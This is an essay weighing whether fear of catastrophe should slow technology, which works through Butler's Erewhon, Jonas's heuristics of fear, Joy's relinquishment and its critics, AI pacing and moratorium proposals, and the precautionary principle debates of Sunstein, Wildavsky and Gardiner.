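# Should fear of catastrophe slow technology? Warnings, precaution and the cost of stagnation

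## The question and the terms it needs

People have disagreed since at least the age of steam about whether fear of a catastrophe is a good reason to slow a technology. The English writer Samuel Butler included an early plea for slowing in *Erewhon*, a satirical novel published at the end of March 1872. Its narrator visits an imaginary country whose people long ago destroyed most of their machines, and he translates the treatise that persuaded them to do it. In the chapter called *The Book of the Machines*, the treatise's writer fears machines for "the extraordinary rapidity with which they are becoming something very different", not for what they already are, and he wants this movement "jealously watched, and checked while we can still check it". In September 2026 several heads of AI companies made a similar plea about their own products. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was the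 first, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI soon backed him, according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*.

It is hard to say how seriously Butler meant the plea. He traced the machine chapters to an article he wrote for a New Zealand newspaper in 1863 under the name Cellarius. Pessimists Archive's *A Warning About AI from 1863 (!)* reprints the article, in which he demands the destruction of every machine of every sort. In the novel, he gives the plea to an invented foreigner and has a second foreigner answer it. Some reviewers took the chapters as a joke at Darwin's expense, which Butler denied.

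The passage is a good place to start because the Erewhonian moves through three demands in two sentences: watching the machines, curbing their advance, and destroying the most advanced ones in use, which he concedes are harmless. A reader could easily accept the first demand and reject the last.

### Two claims

People in this dispute often defend or attack two claims as if they were one. The first is that fear of catastrophe should slow technical progress. The second is that warnings are worth having even when their predictions are uncertain or wrong, because they restrain overindulgence. A warning here means a public claim that a technology may cause serious harm, made so that someone will act before the harm is proven.

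The claim about warnings can be true even when the claim about slowing is false. Suppose an engineer warns that a new car battery may catch fire on very hot days. The manufacturer already has to wait three months for factory equipment, and it spends two weeks of that time on heat tests. The tests reveal a weak seal, and the engineers replace it without delaying the battery's release. If the tests had revealed no fault, the engineer would have been wrong, but the company would have paid to check something it had only assumed about its battery. Whether the tests were worth running in that case depends on how likely the fault seemed beforehand and how much they cost. Neither case gives a reason to hold back batteries.

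The two claims also need different support, so a person can consistently hold either without the other. Someone who wants to slow a technology has to show that the danger is serious, that extra time would reduce it, and that the reduction is worth what people go without in the meantime. Someone who defends warnings has to show that people hear them, respond sensibly, and keep listening after a few have come to nothing. Slowing could be right and public warnings useless if, for example, a government had good private evidence of a danger and public alarm would only produce panic.

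### Overindulgence

Overindulgence means developing or using a technology faster or further than the evidence of its safety supports, because the gains come early to those who decide and the harms come late or fall on others. Speed alone is not overindulgence, so a vaccine that goes from laboratory to clinic in a year with good trial data does not count. An honest mistake by people who would have borne the harm themselves does not count either.

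Butler also describes the pull of early gains. In a later chapter, *The Machines*, the treatise reports the reasoning of people who would put up with being ruled by machines. They argue that most of mankind will accept any arrangement that brings better food and clothing at a lower price, and that the change will be too gradual for anyone to feel a shock. Sixty-odd years later the American sociologist Robert K. Merton included a similar idea in his list of reasons why people fail to foresee the results of their actions. *The "Merton Classification" in Sociology of the Unintended and Unexpected* (Mica, 2015) gives the list, which includes ignorance, error and the "imperious immediacy of interests", by which Merton meant wanting the immediate result so much that one does not consider the later ones.

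Harm to third parties works differently, since it can lead even a developer who judges the risks correctly to go too far. In *Technology Speed Limits*, the economists Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a company whose payoff is a convex function of society's payoff, meaning that each unit of society's gain affects the company at least as much as each unit of society's loss. As a made-up example, suppose a product has even chances of bringing society a gain of 10 or a loss of 12. On average, society loses 1. A company that collects the whole gain but bears only half the loss expects 5 minus 3, a profit of 2, so it goes ahead even though society, with the same information, would hold back.

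Competition adds to this. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company and each country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. An older essay on the Long Now Foundation's website, first published in *Time*, likewise argues that if one nation declines the next technological revolution, another will gladly take it up. Under such pressure, everyone can end up moving faster than any of them would choose, even if no one is especially reckless.

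People can also simply be too enthusiastic about a technology. *The Invisible Future*, a book chapter on technological prediction, collects some past hopes for atomic power, including family nuclear rockets, fuel at "zero cost" and a society without classes or borders. Family nuclear rockets never arrived, so this is evidence of inflated hope rather than harm. Such hope matters because people who expect free energy will accept more risk to get it.

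None of this proves that overindulgence is the usual error. Officials can also have incentives to be more cautious than the evidence supports. An official who approves a dangerous product will be criticized for years, while most of the people whom a delayed product would have saved never learn that it could have saved them. He can also use a warning to justify excessive caution.

### What a warning can lead to

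The mildest response to a warning is to keep watch and record what happens. The next is testing, which need not delay the technology. For example, Amodei wants outside evaluators inside AI companies, with much the same access as employees. A government can also prepare to slow a technology without yet slowing it. *Pacing the Frontier* asks for little more than this. It calls for American support for an international effort to develop the tools that deliberate pacing would need.

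Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast a technology's capabilities grow, without stopping it. Koh and Sanguanmoo define a precise version, called an adaptive speed limit, in which the regulator caps the technology's scale in each period and adjusts the cap as evidence comes in. The company faces no penalty below the cap and an infinite penalty above it. The reasoning is that people learn about a technology both by using more of it and by letting time pass. Using more of it risks irreversible harm, while waiting delays the gains. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the speed limit gives the best worst-case guarantee when the regulator does not know what the company knows or how far the company's interests differ from society's. Their model assumes that the technology is simply good or bad and that its scale can never be reduced, so the proof supports this type of policy but does not establish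 a specific limit on growth.

A pause is a temporary stop to a defined activity, and it can be conditional. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a "pause button" that would block only those AI training runs that exceed agreed safety thresholds. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) shows why pausing can be difficult, using a model of a developer that has promised both to keep the danger below a ceiling and to finish by a deadline. The pause has to begin before the danger exceeds the ceiling, last long enough for safety research to protect the work that resumes afterwards, and fit within the developer's lead, which is the spare time before the deadline. In one of the paper's cases, even an immediate pause would have to last 35.5 months, but the lead is only 12 months.

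A moratorium is wider and stops a whole field, whether agreed or imposed, until stated conditions are met. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues for a moratorium on work toward superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. It would restrict both computing power and research on better algorithms, because progress in either could make up for limits on the other, and it would need enforcement everywhere. According to the paper, a shorter stop of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might still not be enough.

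The most extreme option is permanent renunciation, as in the novel. The Erewhonians destroy every invention of the previous 271 years, a cutoff they settle on after years of arguing over whether to spare a mangle popular with washerwomen. Civil wars follow and nearly ruin the country. The treatise, *The Machines*, anticipates some of this, comparing the sudden loss of steam power to a doubling of the population with no extra food.

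An objection to one of these responses often doesn't apply to the others. The famine that would follow the loss of steam is a strong reason not to take away machines people already depend on, but it has no bearing on a moratorium on machines nobody has built. The gap between 35.5 months and 12 rules out a pause in that case, but not testing. The point about rival countries is an objection to stopping alone, and a much weaker one to an agreement that also binds the rivals. People who issue warnings make a similar mistake when they show that a technology needs watching and then write as though they had shown that it needs to be stopped.

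### False alarms, misses and self-defeating prophecies

It would be convenient to judge warnings by their record. One would list the warnings and the disasters, and sort them like this:

| | Serious harm followed | No serious harm followed |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone warned** | A miss, if people ignored the warning; otherwise a correct warning on which they acted too little or too late | A false alarm or a self-defeating prophecy |
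| **Nobody warned** | A miss | Nothing to explain |

A false alarm is a warning of a harm that would not have happened even if nobody had acted. A miss is a serious harm that came without a warning, or after a warning that people ignored. A self-defeating prophecy is a warning that fails as a prediction because people acted on it and prevented the harm.

Weather services score tornado warnings with much the same table, and it works fairly well because a warning does not affect the tornado. A warning about a technology can change the outcome it predicts if people act on it. When a warning is followed by no catastrophe, it may have been a false alarm or a self-defeating prophecy, one that prevented the harm it predicted. Telling the two apart requires knowing what would have happened if everyone had carried on as before, which a list of outcomes does not include.

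Merton described such predictions in 1936. Econlib, an online economics library, gives the example of the twentieth-century fear that population growth would bring mass starvation. In Econlib's account, this fear helped to spur the advances in farming that made starvation unlikely. The absence of famine does not by itself show that the fear helped, because plant breeders had other reasons to want better crops. If the fear did help, the example is evidence that warnings are worth having, but it does not support the idea that fear should slow progress, because the remedy was more technology.

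Chance makes warnings even harder to sort. Suppose experts issue ten separate warnings, each of a harm that they correctly estimate has a one in ten chance of happening. If nobody acts, on average nine of the ten will count as false alarms, and the experts' record will look bad even though their estimates were right. Timing adds to the difficulty, because a harm that has not happened after twenty years may still happen after forty.

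Because of the same uncertainty, anyone whose prediction fails can always say that the warning worked. To test this excuse, we can ask who acted, what they changed, and whether the change could have removed the danger, and then look for places where nobody acted. If those places came to no harm either, the excuse is weak.

### Delay and stagnation

Slowing a technology can cause two kinds of loss, delay and stagnation, which people who object to slowing it often treat as one. A delay postpones a gain, and faster progress later can make up the lost ground. Stagnation is a lasting fall in the rate of technical progress. A technology that improves by 2 per cent a year is about 2.7 times as good after fifty years. If work stops for two years and then resumes at the old rate, the result after fifty years is about 4 per cent lower, and a little extra effort would close that gap. If the rate instead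 falls to 1 per cent for good from the start, the result is 39 per cent lower, and the gap keeps growing.

A delay still does harm, and for some people nothing can make up for it. Amodei, who wants "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability, also writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A delay can also turn into stagnation if skilled people leave the field or a temporary rule stays in force after the reason for it has gone. But a warning does not necessarily cause the slowdown that follows it. According to the essay on the Long Now Foundation's website, cars, telephones and jet travel changed quickly for a while, then settled down once stability became more valuable than further change.

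### What different kinds of evidence can settle

Philosophical argument can show whether a person who gives special weight to the worst outcome is being consistent and what else that view commits him to, but it cannot establish how likely that outcome is. The same limit applies to the precautionary principle, the rule that a serious threat can justify protective action before there is scientific proof. Decision models help to locate a disagreement by showing which probability or loss would have to change before the advice changed. Growth models similarly help to show how much risk the gains from a technology could justify, but neither kind of model supplies the probabilities. History can establish that a particular warning did good or did damage, but people remember some warnings and forget many others. Where researchers have measured the money or lives lost to a delay, the figure is often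 reliable for that one case, but they can rarely compare that loss with the harm from an accident that did not happen. Experiments and surveys bear directly on the claim about warnings because they show how people behave after alarms, including false ones, though usually for hazards that recur and that most people survive. The record of AI companies and governments shows what people with money and power at stake did when warned, but it is still too short to show what would have happened if they had acted differently.

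## Philosophical arguments for taking fear as a guide

The best-known defence of fear as a guide to technology is *The Imperative of Responsibility*, by the German-born philosopher Hans Jonas, published in German in 1979 and in English in 1984. Jonas worried most about ecological ruin and the genetic engineering of human beings, but he did not oppose technology as such. According to *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'* (Dinneen, 2014), scholars generally agree that the book laid the theoretical foundation for the precautionary principle, though Jonas never used that phrase.

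### Jonas's argument

Jonas starts from a gap between power and foresight. Older moral philosophy dealt with acts whose effects were nearby and easy to predict, such as telling a lie. The effects of modern technology spread across the planet, add up over time and often can't be undone. According to a review of the book in the Claremont Review of Books, our power to change the world grows exponentially while our power to anticipate the results tends to shrink. Immanuel Kant's test for a rule of action is whether you could want everyone to follow it. Jonas objected that a rule could pass this test and still sacrifice later generations. Henriques (2025), in *Entre a destruição e a redenção*, suggests economic growth as an example. Everyone alive can consistently want it, but the ecological damage falls mainly on people not yet born.

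Jonas next argues that we recognise a good most clearly when we imagine losing it, so "moral philosophy must consult our fears prior to our wishes". He mentions Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. A reader who recoils from its contented, engineered citizens discovers that he cares about something besides contentment. Jonas calls this method the heuristics of fear, a heuristic being an aid to discovery. The imagined future doesn't have to be an accurate forecast, so a novel will do. The argument is persuasive, but recoiling from Huxley's world only tells us what is worth protecting, not whether anyone is about to build that world.

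Jonas meant a fear that takes deliberate effort, not panic. Fear of a violent death comes without effort, and he thought it was already enough to restrain governments from nuclear war. Hardly anyone feels that kind of fear for people who will live three centuries from now. Jonas concluded that we have a duty to work out the distant effects of what we do, and a further duty to let those effects frighten us.

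He concludes that the bad forecast should outweigh the good one when everything is at stake. His reason is the axiom that nobody may gamble with the existence or the essence of humanity as a whole. People may risk their own lives to live better, but no improvement in living standards entitles them to risk everyone's.

Jonas's argument depends mostly on the axiom, because ignorance of the future does not by itself favour the pessimist. A technology that nobody can predict may turn out better than expected as well as worse. In the excerpts in the Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, the computer scientist Michael Dertouzos draws the opposite lesson from the same ignorance. He argues that because we still can't say whether cars have been good for society on balance, we can't decide in advance which technologies to give up. Jonas avoids this conclusion only by treating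 one kind of loss as beyond compensation. He first asks readers to accept that without proof. Later he tries to derive it from nature, arguing that having purposes is better than having none and that only humans can take responsibility for other living things. In an endnote he admits that this "exploits a spontaneous preference" in his readers. Most people do prefer that humanity survive, but far fewer would agree that no gain could justify even the smallest risk to its survival.

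One objection is that anyone who can imagine the end of the world could then veto anything. Jonas has a fairly good reply, which is that his rule covers only total losses, so a regional famine or a reactor accident falls outside it. He also wanted the forecasts to come from a new science that would combine ecology, engineering and economics. Franzini Tibaldeo (2015) stresses in *The Heuristics of Fear* that Jonas called fear a useful "first word" in the search for what is good, but never the last.

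That removes most of the vetoes, but not all. "Essence" can be read broadly. In his final chapter Jonas argues that people would lose their dignity in a society where machines did all the necessary work, so his rule could forbid a technology that nobody expects to kill anyone. A rule without a minimum probability can also forbid every option at once. Suppose a laboratory that studies viruses might release one that kills everybody, but might also find the vaccine for a natural virus that would otherwise do the same. The mere possibility of catastrophe counts against both keeping the laboratory open and closing it. To choose, we have to ask which outcome is more likely, even though the rule was meant to make that unnecessary.

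### Prophecies made to fail

Jonas anticipated the complaint that prophets of doom are usually wrong. He argued that it would be unjust to mock alarmists when things turn out less badly than they warned, because "the prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming" and "to have been wrong may be their merit".

The word "may" matters because this defence covers self-defeating prophecies but not false alarms. The Claremont Review of Books compares Jonas to his biblical namesake, Jonah, whose warnings saved a city by leading it to repent. But readers of the Bible story know that the city would otherwise have perished.

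He has a better argument near the end of the book, where he concedes that he has been one-sided. He appeals to Aristotle's advice that people should lean away from whichever fault they are more prone to. He says that hope and daring should lead at some times, but not in his own. On this view, fear corrects an existing tendency toward overindulgence. The argument doesn't require the axiom about humanity's survival, and it applies to smaller harms too. But it does require that the tendency be real, which is a factual question and may have different answers in different fields. By the same advice, a drug regulator who already refuses too much would need more daring.

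Jonas thought people could learn to be moved by a distant catastrophe. The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy, who took up his argument in *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* (2002), was less hopeful. He argued that people often know a catastrophe is coming but don't believe it in a way that would make them act. He blamed the usual picture of the future as a set of branching paths, in which a preventable catastrophe is only one path among many and so seems unreal until it happens. His remedy, "enlightened doomsaying", is to think of the catastrophe as already fixed in the future, as the past is fixed, and to work back from it to what we should do now.

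This creates a paradox, because believing a forecast can make it false. Suppose people act whenever they believe a forecast of disaster and relax whenever they believe a forecast of safety, and suppose that acting always prevents disaster and relaxing always leads to it. Then no forecast that people believe can come true. If a doomsayer's warning prevents the disaster, his claim that it was fixed was false.

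Dupuy saw this difficulty and responded by leaving some chance that the disaster happens by accident, so that it remains part of the future however well people behave. He was thinking of nuclear deterrence, under which a war could start without anyone intending it. This removes the contradiction but gives up much of the original idea, because a disaster that people will probably prevent but that might still happen is an ordinary risk, and an ordinary warning can describe it. Only advice about how to picture the risk remains, and whether that advice makes people act or give up is a question for psychology.

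### Fear of stagnation

Fear of catastrophe can also be a reason to develop technology faster. RWallace (2009), in *Why safety is not safe*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, imagines a librarian travelling by horse and cart in the year 3009. He has read that people once flew to the moon, and he wants to know what went wrong. He never finds out, because progress stopped without a great war or plague that would have left a trace. Humanity stays on Earth and dies out when the ageing sun changes the climate.

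RWallace cites the example of China, whose fleets reached East Africa in the fifteenth century but had vanished by the sixteenth, for political reasons that historians still cannot fully explain. In the past, when one civilisation faltered, another carried on, but he worries that a globalised world may soon have no outsiders left to do so. He also thinks people are biased because they vividly picture the dangers of new technology, including imaginary ones, and struggle to see the real dangers of doing without it.

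RWallace's method is very close to Jonas's own. He asks readers to picture a remote loss, let it trouble them, and learn from it what they cherish. The loss he describes is also total, so it meets Jonas's condition. Jonas's rule gives the bad forecast more weight than the good one, but it is unclear which of the two bad forecasts should take priority.

The best reply is that a society can usually recover from a slowdown but not from extinction. The danger in RWallace's story also takes an immense time to arrive, which leaves many chances to restart, and pausing one technology is far from ending all progress. The reply is weaker if the restraint is worldwide and permanent, or if the restrained technology would have prevented another disaster. It is also uncertain whether a civilisation could recover from a collapse. Some of the essay's commenters thought it couldn't, because earlier generations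 have already mined the ores that are easy to reach. Another answered that the wreckage of an industrial civilisation would make better ore than any natural deposit.

So the two fears have the same form, but one may deserve more weight than the other. One commenter said that the disagreement depended on how likely each danger is, which is an empirical question. That seems right, and it means that neither Jonas nor RWallace can settle the disagreement by describing his catastrophe more vividly.

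### Fear and strong government

Jonas doubted that comfortable people would cut their consumption voluntarily, and he wondered what sort of government could make them. In theory he saw advantages in Marxist rule, which promised planning according to need, the power to carry out the plan, and a habit of frugality. He admitted that actual Marxist governments pursued growth as eagerly as other governments. He still wrote of a "well-intentioned, well-informed tyranny possessed of the right insights", and of the possible need for a noble lie, Plato's term for a myth that rulers tell the public for its own good.

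Critics have called this eco-authoritarianism. Dinneen replies that Jonas is applying the heuristics of fear in these passages, describing the tyranny so that people will restrain themselves while they are still free to choose. Franzini Tibaldeo also reads the passages as a provocation and says that Jonas raised eco-tyranny only to show what people must avoid.

Jonas may have meant this only as a provocation, though he also wrote that the solution should come "freely if possible, compelled if necessary", which sounds more serious. Whatever he intended, a better reply is that his rule also forbids us to risk a tyranny that might never end. Jonas wants to protect the essence of humanity as well as its existence, and he considers freedom part of that essence, so such a tyranny would be a total loss. Anyone who follows the rule must therefore give pessimistic forecasts about emergency powers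 as much weight as pessimistic forecasts about the climate.

Defending Jonas on the grounds that he was using rhetoric also creates a problem, because if he exaggerated the need for tyranny in order to make people act, readers may wonder what else he exaggerated. Dinneen himself places the heuristics of fear somewhere between "the good lie and the grim truth".

### Joy's case for giving up research

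Jonas said little about why one technology should frighten us more than another. Joy (2000), in the *Wired* essay *Why the future doesn't need us*, offered a reason. Bill Joy, then chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, thought that genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (building things molecule by molecule) could all lead to things that copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, a self-copying organism or machine can multiply beyond anyone's control. Nuclear weapons had also required rare materials and closely guarded information, at least for a time. Joy expected the new technologies to require only knowledge, so a small group or even one person could cause a disaster. He thought people would reach that point through a series of small advances, each sensible in itself.

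His remedy, relinquishment, was "to limit development of the technologies that are too dangerous" by not pursuing certain kinds of knowledge. His argument is stronger than merely pointing out that harm is possible, because he explains how the harm would happen and why people might not be able to reverse it. But he doesn't show how likely the harm is or whether relinquishment would prevent it. His critics concentrated on the remedy.

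The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions had first alarmed Joy, accepted that the dangers were real. Kurzweil (2000) argued that the technologies were coming anyway and called for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. In an essay in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, he explained why he thought it impossible to give up whole fields. The biotechnology that could produce a deadly germ also produces new treatments for cancer. No one could cancel nanotechnology like a single project, because miniaturisation leads to it in every industry. A broad ban would drive the work underground and leave the expertise with the least responsible people.

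Kurzweil instead proposed "fine-grained relinquishment", giving up only the most dangerous designs. Researchers would agree, for example, not to build machines that can copy themselves in a natural environment. Any machine that did copy itself would have to get its instructions from a secure central server, which could withhold them. He admitted that this safeguard would not work for living things, because they carry their own instructions.

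Kurzweil cited computer viruses as evidence that this kind of management can succeed. They had not destroyed the networks they spread through, because people kept developing defences. The comparison is weaker than he thought. The defences improved because people survived each attack and learned from it, whereas Joy feared an accident that would leave no second chance. Kurzweil replied that people would take a deadly threat far more seriously. They probably would, but they might still be unable to stop it. His narrower proposal survives this criticism, and nothing in Jonas's work conflicts with it.

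The philosopher Max More was harsher in the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish the Future* (2000). He put the chance of worldwide relinquishment at practically zero, since six billion people would never agree and governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are easier to detect. If only responsible people held back, they would disarm themselves and leave the technology to others. More compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's Wager, the argument that belief in God is the best bet because it demands little and may bring an infinite reward. He granted that relinquishment would be right if it greatly reduced the risk of extinction and sacrificed little, but he denied both conditions. Billions of people were ill or hungry, and relinquishment would give up technologies that might help them.

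Most of this is a dispute about facts, and better evidence could settle it. But More also says that relinquishment might not be the most ethical choice even if it did improve humanity's odds of survival, because he values the search for knowledge and the drive to overcome human limits above mere survival. This directly contradicts Jonas's axiom. Few people who object to slowing technology go so far, and their objection doesn't require it. More's practical advice is to speed up in open societies and build defences first, but he gives no reason to think that defence will keep ahead of attack.

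Brown and Duguid (2001), in *Don't Count Society Out*, accuse Joy of tunnel vision because he forecasts a technology's future as though nobody would react to it. In the late 1990s genetically modified crops seemed unstoppable to both supporters and opponents, but protests, boycotts and new rules followed. One company made less than $1 million from licensing a modified corn called StarLink and faced costs of hundreds of millions of dollars when the corn got into other crops. Brown and Duguid also note that anything that copies itself depends on its surroundings, which people can change.

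Some of Brown and Duguid's reassurances are now outdated. They doubted that machines were a serious threat partly because machines could not converse or learn in any significant way, and they cited a poll at a robotics conference in 2000 that rated the possibility of robots displacing humans at zero out of five. Their general point holds up better, but it does not make warnings useless. Society reacted to modified crops because somebody raised the alarm. Brown and Duguid hope and believe that Joy will turn out to be wrong, but they think he was right to speak. They object to alarm without a visible remedy because it can leave people feeling that nothing can be done, a risk that Dupuy's fixed catastrophe shares.

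### Jonas and artificial intelligence

Henriques uses Jonas's philosophy to defend one of the most drastic proposals about AI. In March 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote in *Time* that the most likely result of building superhuman AI under anything like present conditions was the death of everyone on Earth. He called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, enforced if necessary by air strikes on rogue data centres. Henriques says he isn't competent to defend the proposal on technical grounds, but he argues that, on Jonas's terms, the mere possibility that AI will destroy humanity is reason enough to pause it.

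Yudkowsky thought extinction was the obvious outcome, not merely a possible one, and he gave reasons that experts can dispute. Henriques's version no longer depends on those reasons, but it then applies equally to any other technology that someone can imagine ending the world. His case would be stronger if he relied on a 2022 survey that he mentions only in passing, in which the median AI expert put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe loss of human control at 10 per cent. A risk of that size calls for action under many moral views, including some that reject Jonas's axiom.

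Henriques's argument also depends on an unnecessary moratorium doing little harm. If the critics of AI are right and nobody stops, he writes, you and your children die. If the enthusiasts are right and the world stops anyway, all that happens is a pause in technology and in capitalist competition. Without this premise, there would be serious losses on both sides and we would have to weigh them. Yudkowsky thought that making superhuman AI safe could take 30 years or more. RWallace claims that more than fifty million people die every year for want of better technology, a figure that must include nearly all deaths. If AI could have prevented even one in a hundred of those deaths, a 30-year delay would mean 15 million more people dying. Accepting that may be justified to avoid a 10 per cent chance of extinction, but it is a far greater loss than a pause in competition. Bombing another country's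 data centres could also start a war between nuclear powers, and under Jonas's rule we would have to give that forecast priority too.

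## The precautionary principle, its critics and its rivals

Jonas's rule covers only the loss of everything, while the precautionary principle, of which he was a forerunner, also covers much smaller losses. Governments have written the principle into treaties and laws. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein writes that at least fourteen international documents contain some version of it. The versions differ so much that a critic and a defender of the principle may be arguing about different rules.

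### Rio and Wingspread

Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) tells states to apply a precautionary approach as far as they are able. Where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", a state may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. A government can still reject a measure because it costs too much without breaking this rule.

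The second wording comes from a January 1998 meeting of 32 scientists, lawyers, officials and activists at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. The Science and Environmental Health Network convened the meeting, and its *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) reproduces the agreed statement. Under this wording, any threat of harm to health or the environment is enough to call for precaution, and the person who proposes an activity, "rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof".

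| Part of the principle | Rio | Wingspread |
|---|---|---|
| **Threshold of harm** | Serious or irreversible damage | Any harm to human health or the environment |
| **Threshold of evidence** | A threat, without full scientific certainty | A threat, even if science has not fully established some causes and effects |
| **Required response** | Do not let uncertainty postpone cost-effective measures | Take precautionary measures, after examining all the alternatives |
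| **Burden of proof** | No rule | On whoever proposes the activity |

Neither wording specifies how much evidence makes something a threat. One participant at Wingspread spoke of "a reasonable suspicion", according to *The Precautionary Principle*, a commentary on the website of the Institute for Agriculture and Trade Policy. The philosopher Hopster says a doom scenario should meet some minimum standard of plausibility, since otherwise we would have to guard against every catastrophe anyone can imagine.

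Such a threshold is hard to apply when people disagree about how much uncertainty there is. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (McClelland, 2026) describes this problem in the debate about whether an AI system could suffer. Some people confidently rule out consciousness in today's language models, while others think the question is open. A rule that takes effect once there is enough uncertainty can't settle their dispute.

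How hard the burden of proof is to meet depends just as much on what the developer has to prove. SEHN's introduction to the Wingspread statement says that those responsible for an activity "must vouch for its harmlessness", but nobody could do this even for an ordinary product such as a kitchen knife. The statement itself is less strict. In *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, the law professor Noah Sachs defends a milder reading, in which firms must research the dangers of their products before any harm occurs but need not eliminate all risk.

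Versions of the principle also differ in the response they require. Sunstein borrows a list of four from another legal scholar, Richard Stewart. The mildest is only that uncertainty should not prevent regulation. A "margin of safety" version keeps an activity below the level at which anyone has found or predicted harm. A "best available technology" version requires the best known safeguards, and a "prohibitory" version bans the activity. Both of these make an exception if the activity's supporters can show that it presents no appreciable risk.

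### Sunstein's objection

Sunstein accepts the weak versions of the principle. He calls them a truism, but a useful one, because people sometimes demand certainty before they will pay for protection. He cites a poll in which nearly a fifth of Americans opposed any costly step against global warming until "we are sure" that it is a problem.

Sunstein criticizes the strong version of the principle, which he defines as requiring regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. The usual complaint is that such a rule would bankrupt us. Sunstein thinks this complaint is incomplete, because a poor future is also dangerous and the principle should therefore forbid it as well. He argues that the principle gives no guidance because it forbids every option, including precaution itself.

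His example of arsenic in drinking water shows how this happens. In 2001 the American government had to decide whether to lower the legal limit from 50 parts per billion to 10. The lower limit would cost more than $200 million a year. Estimates of the lives it would save ranged from 5 to 112 a year.

The first option is to keep the limit at 50, which might kill as many as 112 people a year. Scientists disagree about the true number, but the strong principle applies even when the science is unsettled, so it forbids keeping the limit.

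Lowering the arsenic limit to 10 parts per billion might poison some of the people it was supposed to protect. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency said that the cost of removing arsenic had already forced some water companies to close. Their customers dug wells, and the well water was worse. In parts of the West and Midwest, natural arsenic reaches 700 parts per billion or more. Since the lower limit also poses a possible risk to health, the precautionary principle forbids it.

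A compromise of 20 would not satisfy the strong principle, which applies to any harm, however small. That limit would leave some arsenic in the water and might still close some water companies.

To choose a limit, we need the numbers that the principle leaves out. The lower limit costs about $1.8 million per life saved if it saves 112 people a year, and about $40 million if it saves 5. In the second case, five extra deaths a year from bad wells would cancel the benefit.

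The same problem arises beyond arsenic. Strict testing keeps bad drugs off the market but also delays good ones, and the size of that loss is an empirical question. A ban on nuclear power may lead a country to burn more coal. Sunstein says people overlook such effects because they feel losses more keenly than missed gains, assume that nature is benign, and focus on whichever danger comes to mind most easily. Someone who considers only the arsenic in tap water, for example, will find the principle's advice clear.

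The objection is decisive against the rule as Sunstein defines it. It is less damaging to the Wingspread statement, which also calls for examining the alternatives. The government could, for example, pay for filters in small towns so that fewer people have a reason to dig wells. Even when both options are dangerous, shifting the burden of proof settles who must produce evidence and what happens until they do. This is why Sachs can reject the charge of paralysis.

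The strong precautionary principle is biased towards the status quo. While a company gathers its evidence, people go without the product, and some may die for lack of it. Sachs denies that the principle ignores such trade-offs. But a regulator who gives equal weight to deaths from a new drug and deaths from its absence has little reason to favour the status quo, apart from the value of keeping his options open until he knows more.

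### Wildavsky's objection

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky had already attacked precaution on practical grounds in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He argued that nobody knows in advance which things are safe, and that people find out by trying them, making mistakes and correcting them. A rule that forbids any trial until someone has proved it harmless also prevents the learning that could supply the proof. Max More, the critic of Joy's case for giving up research, points out that doctors discovered some blood groups only by giving transfusions.

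Wildavsky also argued that wealth makes people safer. Richer societies have better hospitals and stronger houses, and they recover faster from disasters that nobody predicted. A precaution that makes a society poorer can therefore cause deaths even if it prevents the accident it was aimed at.

Trial and error works well when mistakes are small and show up quickly. Asbestos met neither condition, because the diseases it causes take decades to appear, and by then builders had put it into millions of homes. Wildavsky accepted that people should prevent dangers they understand well, and he recommended building a general ability to recover from the rest. That is sensible for most technologies, but not for the kind of accident Joy feared, from which people could not recover.

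The argument from wealth is sound within limits, but it has little bearing on any single decision. A country that spends an extra $200 million on clean water does not become noticeably poorer. The argument matters much more for a rule that would slow a whole economy.

### Four repairs

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended a restricted version of the principle in 2006. He based it on maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. As a general rule, maximin is absurd, since it would forbid crossing the road for anything less than a matter of life and death. Drawing on the political philosopher John Rawls, Gardiner argued that it is reasonable when the people deciding have no reliable probabilities, care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option secures, and could not accept some of the possible outcomes of the other options. He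 added that only realistic outcomes count.

This version escapes Sunstein's objection. In the arsenic case, neither limit secures an acceptable minimum, so the rule doesn't apply and forbids neither. But it rarely applies. Even if a healthy, comfortable person may care little about further gains from technology, a patient waiting for a treatment cares a great deal.

Two later papers dispute the basis of Gardiner's rule. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that a few ordinary navigation practices match our intuitions about caution better than his rule does, and that nobody can rank such practices from weak to strong. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that not knowing the probabilities is the wrong reason for caution, and that we may give extra weight to bad outcomes even when we know exactly how likely they are. That seems closer to how people buy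 insurance, and it lets the worst case count for more without counting for everything, though someone has to decide how much extra weight to give it.

Another philosopher, Daniel Steel, keeps the principle broad but tests each use of it. He requires a precaution to be proportional to the threat. Part of proportionality is consistency, which means that the version of the principle that justifies a precaution must not also condemn it. Among the precautions that pass, he says we should choose the one that achieves its aim at the least cost.

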